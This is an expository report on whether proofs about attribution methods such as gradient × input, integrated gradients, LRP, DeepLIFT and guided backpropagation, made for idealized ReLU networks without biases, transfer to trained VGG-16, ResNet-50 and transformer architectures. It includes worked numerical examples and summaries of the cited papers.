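# Whether proofs about attribution methods on idealized networks transfer to real architectures

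## What a proof about a heat map assumes, and what transfer means

An attribution method scores each input of a neural network by its importance to one chosen output. In an image classifier the inputs are pixels, and the scores form a heat map over the picture. In a language model the inputs are words or parts of words, and the heat map colours the text. Developers use these maps to find out, for example, whether a classifier that labels a photograph "husky" responded to the dog or to the snow behind it.

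Nobody has a set of correct heat maps to check attribution methods against, and the methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean an identical ranking of the inputs. Mathematical proof is a more reliable way to judge the methods, but it requires networks simple enough to analyse, such as those with random weights, no added constants, or very few layers.

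Guided backpropagation is an attribution method known for its crisp heat maps. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) proves that, in a three-layer network with random weights, the method approximately redraws its input image, whatever class the heat map is supposed to explain. The difficulty is knowing what this implies for a trained ResNet or a transformer. This report calls the simplified network in such a proof the idealized network, and each assumption the proof uses a premise. A result transfers when its conclusion also holds, within a stated tolerance, on a network outside the proof.

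### Logits, gradients and a network of two neurons

An image classifier takes pixel values x = (x₁, …, x_d) and computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. Softmax then turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities, where the probability of class c is exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k). Attribution methods usually explain a single logit, written f(x) here, because each probability also depends on the logits of all the other classes.

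The plainest design is a chain of layers. Layer l takes the output a of the layer before it and computes

ReLU(W a + b), with ReLU(t) = max(0, t),

where W is a matrix of weights and b, the bias, is a constant that does not depend on the input. A dense layer connects every input to every output. A convolutional layer slides the same small filters over the whole image, so that each of its outputs depends only on a patch.

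The gradient of f is the list of derivatives ∂f/∂x_i, the rates at which the logit changes when one pixel changes slightly. Backpropagation computes it by working backward from the chosen logit, multiplying by each layer's weights and letting the signal through each ReLU only if the neuron was on. Guided backpropagation also sets negative signals to zero at every ReLU, so its result is generally not the gradient of any function. Gradient × input multiplies each derivative by its input, giving pixel i the score x_i · ∂f/∂x_i.

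Two neurons are enough to see what ReLU does to a function. Take

f(x₁, x₂) = 2 · ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂).

The lines x₁ = x₂ and x₁ = −x₂ cut the plane into four wedges that meet at the origin. Inside each wedge, every neuron stays either on or off, so f is linear there. At (3, 1) both neurons are on and f = 3x₁ − x₂ = 8. At (1, 3) only the second is on and f = x₁ + x₂ = 4. A function that is linear on each of finitely many regions is called piecewise linear. Every network built from linear layers and ReLUs computes such a function, whatever its size.

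At (3, 1) the gradient is (3, −1), so gradient × input gives the scores 9 and −1, which sum to the output, 8. A method has the property of completeness (sometimes called conservation) if its scores sum to the output, or to the difference between the output and the output at a reference input called the baseline. Gradient × input is complete here because the network has no biases, so multiplying the input by a positive number k multiplies the output by k and doesn't switch any neuron on or off. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) use this scaling property in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* to prove that f(x) = ∇f(x) · x for every ReLU network without biases.

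Adding a bias of −1 to the second neuron makes it ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). The output at (3, 1) falls to 7, but the gradient and the two scores don't change, so the scores still sum to 8.

### The parts that idealized networks leave out

Real architectures add several components to the chain, and each affects the premises in its own way. Batch normalization rescales each channel (the output of one filter) by statistics of the training set:

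y = γ (z − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β.

Here γ and β are learned numbers, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and the mean μ and variance σ² are frozen in the trained network. The expression is then a fixed multiple of z plus a fixed constant, so the network remains piecewise linear but has biases, even if its designer left them out of every convolution. Srinivas and Fleuret count these constants as implicit biases and observe that in practical networks they are often much larger than the explicit ones, which makes it hard to treat a batch-normalized network as "nearly bias-free".

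Layer normalization looks almost the same on paper:

y_i = γ_i (z_i − m(z)) / √(v(z) + ε) + β_i.

By contrast, m(z) and v(z) are the mean and variance of the entries of z, recomputed for every input. Doubling every entry of z also doubles the mean and the standard deviation, so the output hardly changes. A layer whose output hardly depends on the scale of its input is not piecewise linear, and the scaling argument behind f(x) = ∇f(x) · x fails for a network containing one.

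A skip connection adds a block's input to its output:

y = z + F(z).

If the block F is piecewise linear and has no biases, the same is true of y. Identities that need only those two premises therefore still hold with skip connections. Arguments about random weights don't automatically carry over, because the term z reaches the next block without being multiplied by any random weights.

Self-attention works on a list of vectors, one for each token (a word, part of a word, or patch of an image). Every token receives a weighted average over the tokens:

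y_i = Σ_j A_ij W_V z_j, with A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d).

The rows of Q and K are the token vectors multiplied by two learned matrices, one for Q and one for K, and d is the length of those rows. The layer would be linear if the weights A were constant, but the network computes A from the tokens, so the input determines both the vectors being averaged and their weights.

VGG-16, one of the two convolutional networks on which researchers most often test heat maps, is close to the chain. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, built the VGG family from 3 × 3 filters with a ReLU after every hidden layer and, in all but one configuration, no normalization. Five max-pooling layers shrink the image by keeping only the largest value in each small window. Max pooling is also piecewise linear, and multiplying its input by a positive number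 multiplies its output by the same number. VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers followed by three dense layers with 4,096, 4,096 and 1,000 outputs, the last being the logits for the ImageNet classes.

ResNet-50 is deeper than VGG-16. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) builds it from blocks of three convolutions, with a skip connection around each block. The skip connection copies the block's input unchanged, except where the number of channels grows and a learned projection is used instead. Batch normalization follows each convolution and precedes the ReLU, and the network ends in global average pooling and one dense layer, as *Exposing Computer Generated Images by Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) describes. Global average pooling replaces each channel with its mean over all positions, so ResNet-50 has no large dense layers like those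 in VGG-16.

A transformer alternates self-attention with small dense networks that process each token separately. It adds a skip connection around each and applies layer normalization throughout. In a vision transformer, the tokens are image patches. *Playing the network backward* (2026) traces the failure of conservation in vision transformers to the attention weights and layer-normalization statistics, because both depend on the input.

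| Premise | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biases | Fails | Fails, mostly through batch normalization | Fails in most designs |
| Piecewise linear | Holds | Holds once the statistics are frozen | Fails |
| A single chain of layers | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Independent random weights | Fails after training | Fails after training | Fails after training |

No row of the table is decisive alone, because whether a failure matters depends on which premises a proof uses and what kind of statement it establishes.

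### Exact identities

The equation f(x) = ∇f(x) · x holds exactly for every network in its class, at every input where the gradient exists. The two-neuron example with a bias is outside that class. At (3, 1) its scores sum to 8 but its output is 7, an error of about 14 percent. Completeness therefore transfers to this network at this input if we tolerate errors of up to 20 percent, but not if we tolerate only 5 percent.

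At (1, −3), however, the neuron with the bias is off. The output is 8, the gradient is (2, −2), and the scores are 2 and 6, which sum to the output. The premise still fails because the network has a bias, but the conclusion holds. A failed premise means only that the proof doesn't apply, not that its conclusion is false, which is easy to overlook in discussions of heat maps. ResNet-50 has biases, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, but showing that gradient × input is incomplete there takes a measurement or a new argument.

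Exact identities have a practical advantage here, because one can often write down the error. For ReLU networks with biases Srinivas and Fleuret prove

f(x) = ∇ₓf · x + ∇_b f · b,

where b collects all the biases and ∇_b f holds the derivatives of the output with respect to them. In the example at (3, 1) the added term is 1 · (−1), precisely the missing −1. On a network like VGG-16 one can compute the term for each image and see how far the simple identity is off.

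The software also has to match the theorem. Srinivas and Fleuret based their heat map, FullGrad, on their corrected identity, whose terms sum exactly to the network's output. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, points out that the practical implementation drops the dense layer's bias terms and enlarges the coarser maps to the size of the image. With those changes, the heat map no longer sums exactly to the output on any architecture.

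### Statements about wide random networks

The theorem on guided backpropagation has a different logical form because it holds only approximately, and with high probability over the random draw of the weights. Nie and colleagues draw all the weights independently from a Gaussian distribution and let the number of filters grow. Each filter contributes mostly noise, but the average over very many filters is close to its expected value, and the theorem describes that average. The error shrinks as the layer widens.

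Width is the easier premise to check, because one can count a real network's filters and compare. The probability is harder to carry over to trained networks. Even if a property holds for 99.9 percent of random networks, every trained network could be in the remaining 0.1 percent, because training searches for weights that classify well and almost no random network has such weights. Nie and colleagues say that their analysis of random networks does not apply directly to trained ones, whose weights may not be independent Gaussians. For trained networks they rely on a separate, rougher argument and on experiments.

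There is also no simple correction term for trained weights, although there was one for the bias. The correction would depend on how trained weights differ from random ones, which varies with the architecture, the data and the layer.

### Impossibility results and counterexamples

Other theorems prove that something exists, usually a network on which a method goes wrong, or that no method can do a certain job for every network in a class. These results carry over to any larger class that contains the original one, because the larger class still includes the counterexample, but not necessarily to a smaller class. For example, ReLU networks with biases include all ReLU networks without them (set the biases to zero), so a misleading heat map found in the bias-free class also counts against the method in the wider one. The inclusion has to be checked, though. Setting a few weights to zero does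 not turn a transformer into a plain ReLU network, so a counterexample for ReLU networks has to be rebuilt before it applies to transformers.

An impossibility proof for a large class of functions may not hold for a smaller class within it. Srinivas and Fleuret prove that, for piecewise-linear functions in general, no heat map can both stay constant within each linear region and be complete in the loose sense that f(x) can be recovered from the map and the input. This is because a linear function of D inputs has D weights and a bias, or D + 1 numbers, while a heat map has room for only D. The obstacle disappears in a bias-free ReLU network, where the plain gradient has both properties, since it is constant on each region and f(x) = ∇f(x) · x.

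The best-known impossibility theorem in the field, from *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024), also needs a rich class of models. In its setting, a person guesses which of two behaviours a model shows near a fixed input x, for instance whether raising one feature raises or lowers the output. The person sees only the attribution scores and may apply any decision rule to them. Sensitivity is the probability that the rule answers "yes" when "yes" is right, and specificity is the probability that it answers "no" when "no" is right, each calculated for the model in the class that makes it lowest.

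The theorem requires the attribution method to be complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores sum to f(x) minus the average of f over a chosen distribution of baselines. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP both meet these conditions. Integrated gradients multiplies the input's difference from the baseline by the average gradient on the straight line between them. SHAP averages a feature's effect over the possible sets of other features present.

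The condition on the models is that the class be moderately rich. In substance, for either of the two behaviours near x the class must contain a model that shows it and whose values farther away bring the scores to the same numbers. The conclusion is then

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

for every decision rule. A coin toss achieves 1, so the scores are of no help.

One input feature suffices to see why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input x = 2, and compare

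g(t) = ReLU(t) and h(t) = 3 · ReLU(t) − 4 · ReLU(t − 1).

The functions g and h are both 0 at the baseline and 2 at the input, so any complete method gives the feature a score of 2 in both cases. But near t = 2, g rises with slope 1 and h falls with slope −1. Suppose a decision rule outputs "rising" with probability q when given a score of 2. Its sensitivity is at most q, because g is rising, and its specificity is at most 1 − q, because h is falling. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

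The function h needs a bias, the −1 inside its second ReLU. A one-input ReLU network without biases has a single slope for all positive t, so a score of 2 at x = 2 forces that slope to be 1. This idealized network is too simple to meet the theorem's richness condition, while real networks, with their many biases and bends, fit it better, which is the reverse of the usual situation. Bilodeau and colleagues hold that neural networks satisfy the condition easily, and they argue this for ReLU networks. A transformer would need its own argument, though there is little reason to expect that argument to fail, given how flexible transformers are.

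The theorem implies less about a particular trained network than its title might suggest, because sensitivity and specificity are defined for the worst model in the class, and training may seldom produce functions that bend the way h does. A heat map from integrated gradients could therefore be a decent guide to the local behaviour of one trained ResNet-50, even though the method offers no useful guarantee over all networks with that architecture.

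Instead of relying on the richness condition, *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives an impossibility result for very simple functions, with a single group of correlated features. It calls this more surprising than failure on complex functions with many linear pieces. The simplicity does help with transfer, since simple functions belong to nearly every class one might care about. But the result shows that linear feature attributions cannot model certain functions, while the theorem that uses the richness condition is about guessing how a model behaves near an input.

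The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies only to attribution methods that are complete and linear. Sarpong and Commey make it sound broader by describing it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not cover it. The gradient is 1 for g and −1 for h, which distinguishes the two functions, and Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that it succeeds when the question about the model is local enough.

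## The equivalence of four methods in ReLU networks without biases

Gradient × input, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT compute attributions differently, but on a ReLU network without biases they all produce the same heat map if integrated gradients and DeepLIFT use an all-zero baseline. This identity is exact and holds for any weights, trained or not. It can fail when the network has biases, as nearly every trained image classifier does.

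Three papers established the equivalence in stages. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) showed that LRP reduces to gradient × input. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) proved when LRP agrees with DeepLIFT. Its proposition does not cover integrated gradients, which *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) later linked to gradient × input.

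### How LRP and DeepLIFT pass scores backward

LRP starts from the chosen logit, whose relevance is its own value, and works back toward the input. Suppose neuron j computes the sum z_j = Σ_i w_ij a_i + b_j from the outputs a_i of the layer below. Under the epsilon rule, neuron i receives

R_i = Σ_j [w_ij a_i / (z_j ± ε)] R_j,

where ε is a tiny number that takes the sign of z_j and keeps the denominator away from zero. Each neuron passes its relevance down in proportion to what each term contributed to its sum.

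DeepLIFT runs the network on the input and on the baseline, and distributes the difference in output across the input features. If a neuron's sum is z̄ on the baseline and z on the input, the method's Rescale rule replaces the derivative of the activation function with its average slope between z̄ and z.

Ancona and colleagues rewrote both methods as ordinary backpropagation with one factor changed. Backpropagation multiplies the signal by f′(z) at every activation function f, while the other two methods multiply it by a different factor. At the end, all three multiply the result by the input or by its difference from the baseline.

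| Method | Factor at an activation function f | Final multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | f′(z) | x_i |
| LRP, epsilon rule | f(z) / z | x_i |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (f(z) − f(z̄)) / (z − z̄) | x_i − x̄_i |

For ReLU, f(z)/z is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative, just like the derivative. LRP therefore equals gradient × input on a ReLU network, as long as ε is negligible. DeepLIFT's factor also becomes f(z)/z if the network has no biases, because the all-zero input then makes every sum in the network zero, so z̄ = 0 throughout. This agreement between LRP and DeepLIFT holds for any activation with f(0) = 0, not only ReLU.

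Gradient × input and LRP agree on the two-neuron network from the previous section, f(x₁, x₂) = 2 · ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂), at the input (3, 1). Gradient × input gives 9 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. Under LRP, each neuron contributes 4 to the output of 8 and so receives a relevance of 4. The neuron with sum 3 − 1 = 2 passes on 4 · 3/2 = 6 to x₁ and 4 · (−1)/2 = −2 to x₂. The neuron with sum 3 + 1 = 4 passes on 3 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. The totals are 9 for x₁ and −1 for x₂.

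Integrated gradients needs a different argument, because it averages ordinary gradients along a line. Without biases, f(kx) = k f(x) for every positive k. Differentiating both sides with respect to x_i gives

k · ∂f/∂x_i (kx) = k · ∂f/∂x_i (x),

so the gradient at kx is the gradient at x. The line from zero to x consists of such points kx, with k between 0 and 1, and the average gradient along it is simply the gradient at x. In the picture of wedges that meet at the origin, the line never leaves its wedge.

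Hesse and colleagues prove a slightly more general result: if f(kx) = k^p f(x) for some power p of at least 1, then integrated gradients equals gradient × input divided by p. They also check that convolutions, average pooling and leaky ReLU preserve this scaling property with p = 1, as max pooling and skip connections do. The result therefore holds at any depth, as long as the network has no biases or normalization.

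### One bias can reverse a ranking

Consider

f(a, b) = ReLU(2a − 1) + ReLU(1.5b)

at a = b = 1. The output is 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. Both neurons are on, so the gradient is (2, 1.5), and because both inputs equal 1 these numbers are also the scores of gradient × input. They sum to 3.5, which is 1 too many, and they rank a above b.

On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the biased neuron switches on halfway. The derivative with respect to a is 0 on the first half of the line and 2 on the second, so it averages 1. The derivative with respect to b is 1.5 throughout. Integrated gradients therefore gives (1, 1.5), which sums to 2.5 and ranks b above a. DeepLIFT gives the same scores, but it uses the biased neuron's average slope. The sum inside that neuron rises from −1 to 1 while its output rises from 0 to 1, so the average slope is ½ and the score of a is 2 · ½ · 1 = 1.

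LRP can give either result, depending on whether the software includes the bias in the denominator. The neuron has a relevance of 1, and the term from a is 2. With the bias, the denominator is 2 − 1 = 1, and a receives 2. Without it, the denominator is 2, and a receives 1.

| Method | Score of a | Score of b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| LRP, bias in the denominator | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
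| LRP, bias left out | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The proofs by Shrikumar et al. and Ancona et al. both include the bias in the denominator. The bias then receives a share of the relevance (here −1), so the input scores alone no longer add up to the output.

Both rankings are valid because they measure different changes to the inputs. Setting a to zero lowers the output by 1 and setting b to zero lowers it by 1.5, which matches integrated gradients. Raising a by one percent adds 0.02 and raising b by one percent adds 0.015, which matches gradient × input. In a network without biases, one heat map shows the effect of small proportional changes and also divides the whole output among the inputs. With a bias, a developer has to choose which of these the map should show.

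DeepLIFT and integrated gradients agree in this example because the sum inside each neuron of the first hidden layer changes at a constant rate as the input moves along a straight line. Averaging the derivative over the line therefore gives exactly the average slope that DeepLIFT uses. For the same reason, the two methods agree on every network with a single hidden layer, with or without biases. The sums inside deeper neurons don't change at a constant rate, so DeepLIFT only approximates integrated gradients in deeper networks.

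### Scores for the biases themselves

Srinivas and Fleuret decompose the output into input terms and bias terms by treating each bias as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1. The enlarged network has no biases, so gradient × input is complete on it. In the worked example, a and b contribute 2 and 1.5 and the bias contributes −1, for a total of 2.5.

Srinivas and Fleuret's decomposition can differ sharply from integrated gradients. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the inner neuron is off, the gradient is zero and the output is 1. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline assigns all of that 1 to x, because the output at zero is 0. The decomposition instead assigns all of it to the outer constant. Srinivas and Fleuret regard this as an advantage because it makes a baseline unnecessary, but a heat map over the inputs alone would be blank.

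The decomposition extends beyond ReLU. For any smooth activation f, the intercept of the tangent line at z, f(z) − f′(z) · z, can serve as an implicit bias. The identity then remains exact on any architecture that can be linearized this way. However, these implicit biases change with the input rather than being constants of the network.

The same bookkeeping underlies Srinivas and Fleuret's impossibility result, that no heat map over the inputs can be both complete and constant within each linear region for all piecewise-linear functions. Near (1, 1) the worked example computes 2a + 1.5b − 1. A network that computes 2a + 1.5b there has the same gradient but outputs 3.5 instead of 2.5, so the gradient and the input don't determine the output. The general argument, which compares D + 1 numbers with D scores, requires the scores to depend continuously on the weights. A contrived discontinuous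 code could pack all the numbers into the scores, but no practical attribution method does this. Besides bias-free networks, Srinivas and Fleuret name one other case in which adding a baseline lets a heat map meet both conditions, which is when the input and its baseline lie in the same linear region.

Integrated gradients is complete, so on functions with biases its scores must vary within a region. In the worked example, its scores for a and b at a = b = t are 2t − 1 and 1.5t whenever t is above ½. The input b scores higher at t = 1, the two scores are equal at t = 2, and a scores higher at t = 3, by 5 to 4.5, although the function is 2a + 1.5b − 1 at all of these points. Srinivas and Fleuret object to the same behaviour using a function that jumps to zero when only one of its two inputs exceeds 1. No ReLU network can compute such a jump, but the network in the worked example has the same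 problem.

### Batch normalization creates biases

One can write the bias that frozen batch normalization introduces directly into the convolution before it. Let that convolution compute z = w · a + c. With s = γ / √(σ² + ε), the two layers together compute

y = (s w) · a + [β + s (c − μ)].

This is a single convolution with weights sw and bias β + s(c − μ). Engineers call this step "folding". Even if c = 0, the bias is β − sμ, which is zero only if β = sμ.

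For instance, take a neuron ReLU(a) without a bias and insert batch normalization before the ReLU, with a mean of 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.5, γ = 1 and β = 0. The result is ReLU(2a − 1), the neuron that reversed the ranking above. Folding doesn't change the function that the network computes, and gradient × input and integrated gradients depend only on that function, so rewriting the layers cannot bring the two methods back together. (Layer normalization, whose statistics change with the input, does not fold like this.)

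On a trained ResNet-50, LRP still equals gradient × input exactly if the software applies the epsilon rule at every layer, includes the folded biases in the denominators and keeps ε negligible. The proofs of the other equivalences no longer apply, so there is no reason to expect integrated gradients or DeepLIFT to agree with these two methods.

### Other activations and multiplicative gates

The equivalences also depend on the activation function. Shrikumar and colleagues state theirs for piecewise-linear activations in general, but their proof covers ReLU, and the equivalence fails for some other piecewise-linear activations. For example, a ReLU capped at 6, which some networks for mobile phones use, has a slope of 0 at z = 8, while f(z)/z is 0.75. On a bias-free tanh network, LRP and DeepLIFT agree because tanh(0) = 0, but gradient × input gives different scores. At z = 2, f(z)/z is about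 0.48 and the derivative is about 0.07.

When f(0) is not zero, LRP can fail completely. The sigmoid function equals ½ at zero, so at z = 0.01 the ratio f(z)/z is about 50, although the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 0.25. Softplus, a smoothed version of ReLU, equals 0.69 at zero and has the same problem. Ancona and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits with ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and softplus. On the sigmoid and softplus networks, LRP concentrated its scores on a few pixels and gave no meaningful heat maps, even though those networks classified at least 98 percent of the test digits correctly. Ancona and colleagues conjecture that the cause is the very large ratio near zero, which fits the arithmetic.

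They also compared the methods on networks that none of the equivalences cover. For a given n, they set 100 random groups of n inputs to zero and correlated the change in the output with the sum of those inputs' scores. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients performed almost alike on most networks, including Inception V3, a large image classifier. On a shallow ReLU network that classified film reviews, all the methods agreed almost perfectly. That network behaved nearly like a linear model, in which each word contributes independently of the others, and the four methods give the same scores on a linear model, with or without a bias.

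The exception was an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word and controls its memory with gates, which multiply one signal by another. DeepLIFT diverged from integrated gradients there and failed to give meaningful results. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the trouble with the function

h(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂).

The example network multiplies two ReLUs and outputs 1 at (2, 1). The paper's version of DeepLIFT uses average slopes for the ReLUs but the ordinary derivative for the product, which gives scores of 1 and 1. These sum to 2 instead of 1, so DeepLIFT loses completeness, a property its designers built it to satisfy. Integrated gradients gives ¾ and ¼, which sum to 1.

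This failure is specific to the version of DeepLIFT that Ancona and colleagues tested. The 2016 description by Shrikumar and colleagues has a separate rule for products, which multiplies the change in each factor by the average of the other factor's baseline and input values. With that rule the scores are ½ and ½, which satisfies completeness, but they still differ from ¾ and ¼, so the equivalence still fails.

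Removing the bias from h only partly restores the equivalence. The function ReLU(x₁) · ReLU(x₂) quadruples when both inputs double, so p = 2 in the statement of Hesse and colleagues, and gradient × input gives exactly twice the scores of integrated gradients. Real LSTMs use sigmoid gates, for which no such power exists. Self-attention also multiplies signals that both depend on the input, so removing biases would not be enough to restore the equivalence in a transformer either.

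### Training networks without biases

Hesse and colleagues design networks to satisfy the premise. They trained AlexNet (an early convolutional classifier), VGG-16 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs each, once with biases and once without. The ResNet-50 was a variant that needs no batch normalization. Top-5 accuracy in the table is the share of images whose correct class is among the network's five highest logits.

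| Network | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Top-5 accuracy without biases | Gap between methods with biases | Gap between methods without biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG-16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 variant | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

The gap is the difference between the gradient × input and integrated-gradients scores, divided by the size of the integrated-gradients score and averaged over all inputs. A blank heat map would have a gap of 100 percent, so on the networks with biases, gradient × input did little better than a blank map at reproducing the values of integrated gradients. The measure can overstate disagreement, since inputs with integrated-gradients scores close to zero can dominate the average, and two maps with a large gap might still highlight the same regions. But the theorem predicts the drop to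 about 1 percent or less on the networks without biases, and Hesse and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the numerical approximation of the integral.

VGG-16 and the ResNet-50 variant had no batch normalization, and their ordinary biases were enough to make the methods disagree. Srinivas and Fleuret observe that the implicit biases from batch normalization are often much larger, so there is little reason to expect better agreement on a standard ResNet-50.

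Removing the biases lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Hesse and colleagues found this drop surprisingly small, and suggest that the layers learn some kind of averaging that compensates for the missing biases. They don't claim that the drop is this small for every architecture, and advise developers to measure it on their own network first. A bias-free network must also output zero for a zero input. But lowering the contrast of a normalized image multiplies all its logits by the same number, so the predicted class stays the same. The bias-free AlexNet kept its accuracy as the contrast fell, while the ordinary AlexNet became much less accurate.

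Integrated gradients needed about 128 gradient computations per image to converge on AlexNet, while the bias-free network needs only one. This speedup matters most when the attribution scores are part of the training objective, for example to penalize a classifier for relying on the background. Hesse and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many baselines. With 32 baselines per image, training took about 130 times as long as with their single-gradient method.

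In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) directly tested the separate question of whether heat maps also become more accurate without biases. They divided each ImageNet image into 16 patches, deleted one patch at a time and recorded how far the correct class's logit fell. They scored each attribution method by the rank correlation between these drops and the total attribution it assigned to each patch. Before testing, they fine-tuned every network on images with missing patches, so that the logit would not fall merely because a deleted patch looked unfamiliar.

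On a standard ResNet-50, gradient × input reached a correlation of 0.07 and integrated gradients with a zero baseline reached 0.196. The theorem implies that these two numbers would be equal on a network without biases. The correlation was higher for every method examined on a ResNet-50 without batch normalization, and higher still for almost every method when the remaining biases were also removed. VGG-16 followed much the same pattern. Before fine-tuning, ResNet-50's top-1 accuracy was 76.1 percent in the standard version, 75.8 percent without batch normalization and 73.5 percent without any biases.

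The equivalence alone can't explain the improvement, because methods that the theorem does not cover also improved, and less accurate networks tended to have better heat maps throughout the benchmark. Hesse and colleagues leave open whether removing batch normalization helped by removing biases or by removing the normalization. They also found that integrated gradients did better on the standard ResNet-50 with random images as baselines (0.255) than with the zero baseline that the equivalence requires.

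Even when the four methods agree, their shared heat map can be misleading. Dejl, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability*, consider a neuron without a bias that computes ReLU(0.9x₁ − x₂), where x₁ indicates chest pain, x₂ indicates that the pain worsens with breathing, and the output is the risk of a heart attack. If a patient has both symptoms, the neuron is off and all four methods give both symptoms a score of zero, although the output would rise to 0.9 without x₂. Dejl and colleagues report that, on average, 49 percent of the neurons in the dense networks they analysed take part in conflicts that gradient-based methods neglect. Their method, CAFE, gives biases separate scores and keeps positive and negative influences apart, so symptoms that cancel each other out remain visible.

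## Guided backpropagation as image recovery in random networks

Nie and colleagues prove that guided backpropagation redraws its input in random three-layer networks. In trained networks, they find a weaker effect, where the copy is missing parts of the image.

### How signals pass a ReLU

Guided backpropagation is based on DeconvNet, a method by Zeiler and Fergus that sends one neuron's activation backward through the network to the image. In *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues built a classifier without max pooling. DeconvNet produced no recognizable structure for the classifier's higher layers, so they developed guided backpropagation.

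Both methods differ from ordinary backpropagation only at the ReLUs. In the table, z is a neuron's sum in the forward pass, and r is the signal that reaches its ReLU in the backward pass.

| Method | Passes r on if | r = 2, z = 1 | r = −2, z = 1 | r = 2, z = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | z > 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| DeconvNet | r > 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Guided backpropagation | z > 0 and r > 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

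Springenberg and colleagues block negative signals because these come from neurons that lower the activation they want to visualize.

### The proof for three layers

The idealized network consists of the image, one convolutional layer with ReLUs, and a dense layer that outputs the logits. It has N filters w_i, and each filter looks at every patch y_j of the image, a patch being a list of p pixel values. Logit k is

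f_k(x) = Σ_i Σ_j v_ijk · ReLU(w_i · y_j),

where v_ijk is the weight from filter i at patch j to class k. Nie and colleagues draw all the v's and all the entries of the w's independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation c. For patch j, guided backpropagation computes

g_j = Σ_i ReLU(v_ijk) · w_i · 1[w_i · y_j > 0],

where the bracket is 1 if the filter is on and 0 otherwise. It then adds each g_j to the image at the position of its patch, and the software rescales the total for display.

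Dividing g_j by N gives an average over filters, which is close to its expected value if the layer is wide. Because the dense layer's weights are independent of the filters, the expected value splits into a product:

E[ReLU(v)] · E[w · 1[w · y_j > 0]].

The left factor is c/√(2π), or about 0.4c, for every class, so the result does not depend on the class. In ordinary backpropagation, this factor is E[v] = 0, which leaves only noise.

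The right factor contains the image. A Gaussian filter is equally likely to point in any direction, and the filters that are on are those that point to the same side as the patch. Take patches of two pixels and eight filters of length 1, spaced 45 degrees apart, with a patch that points to the right. The filters at −45, 0 and 45 degrees are on. Their vertical parts cancel and their sum points exactly to the right, like the patch. For Gaussian filters in any number of dimensions, the same cancellation gives

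E[w · 1[w · y_j > 0]] = c/√(2π) · y_j / ‖y_j‖.

Guided backpropagation therefore returns every patch in its original direction, but scaled to the same norm. To recover the image, Nie and colleagues assume that all patches had equal norms to begin with. Since every pixel away from the border lies in the same number of patches, their sum is then a multiple of x there. Photographs violate this assumption, because once the pixel values are centred on zero, a patch of flat grey has a much smaller norm than one with a strong edge. Faint patches therefore come back as strongly as bold ones, and the map is the image with its local contrast evened out, which a person could still recognize.

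Small patches matter because they reduce the number of filters needed for averaging. Nie and colleagues cite a general bound for averages of random vectors, which implies that on the order of p/ε² filters are enough to keep the error of the average filter below ε with high probability. For weights with standard deviation 1, the expected vector has length 0.4, so ε = 0.1 allows an error of about a quarter of that length.

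Nie and colleagues thank Leon Sixt for finding an error in the proof. The published version still contains a slip in its probability density. A filter that is off contributes nothing by definition, but the density gives it a random component perpendicular to the patch. The mean is zero either way, so the theorem stands.

### Why max pooling makes DeconvNet behave the same way

DeconvNet averages over all filters, whether or not they are on. This includes filters that point away from the patch, so the average is zero. Nie and colleagues accordingly prove that DeconvNet returns noise in the three-layer network.

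Max pooling restores the missing condition. In the backward pass, a max-pooling layer sends each signal only to the neuron that had the largest value in its window. Since ReLU outputs are positive for neurons that are on and 0 for those that are off, that neuron is on unless every neuron in the window is off. The filters that receive a signal therefore nearly always have a positive inner product with their patch, and DeconvNet's formula becomes approximately that of guided backpropagation.

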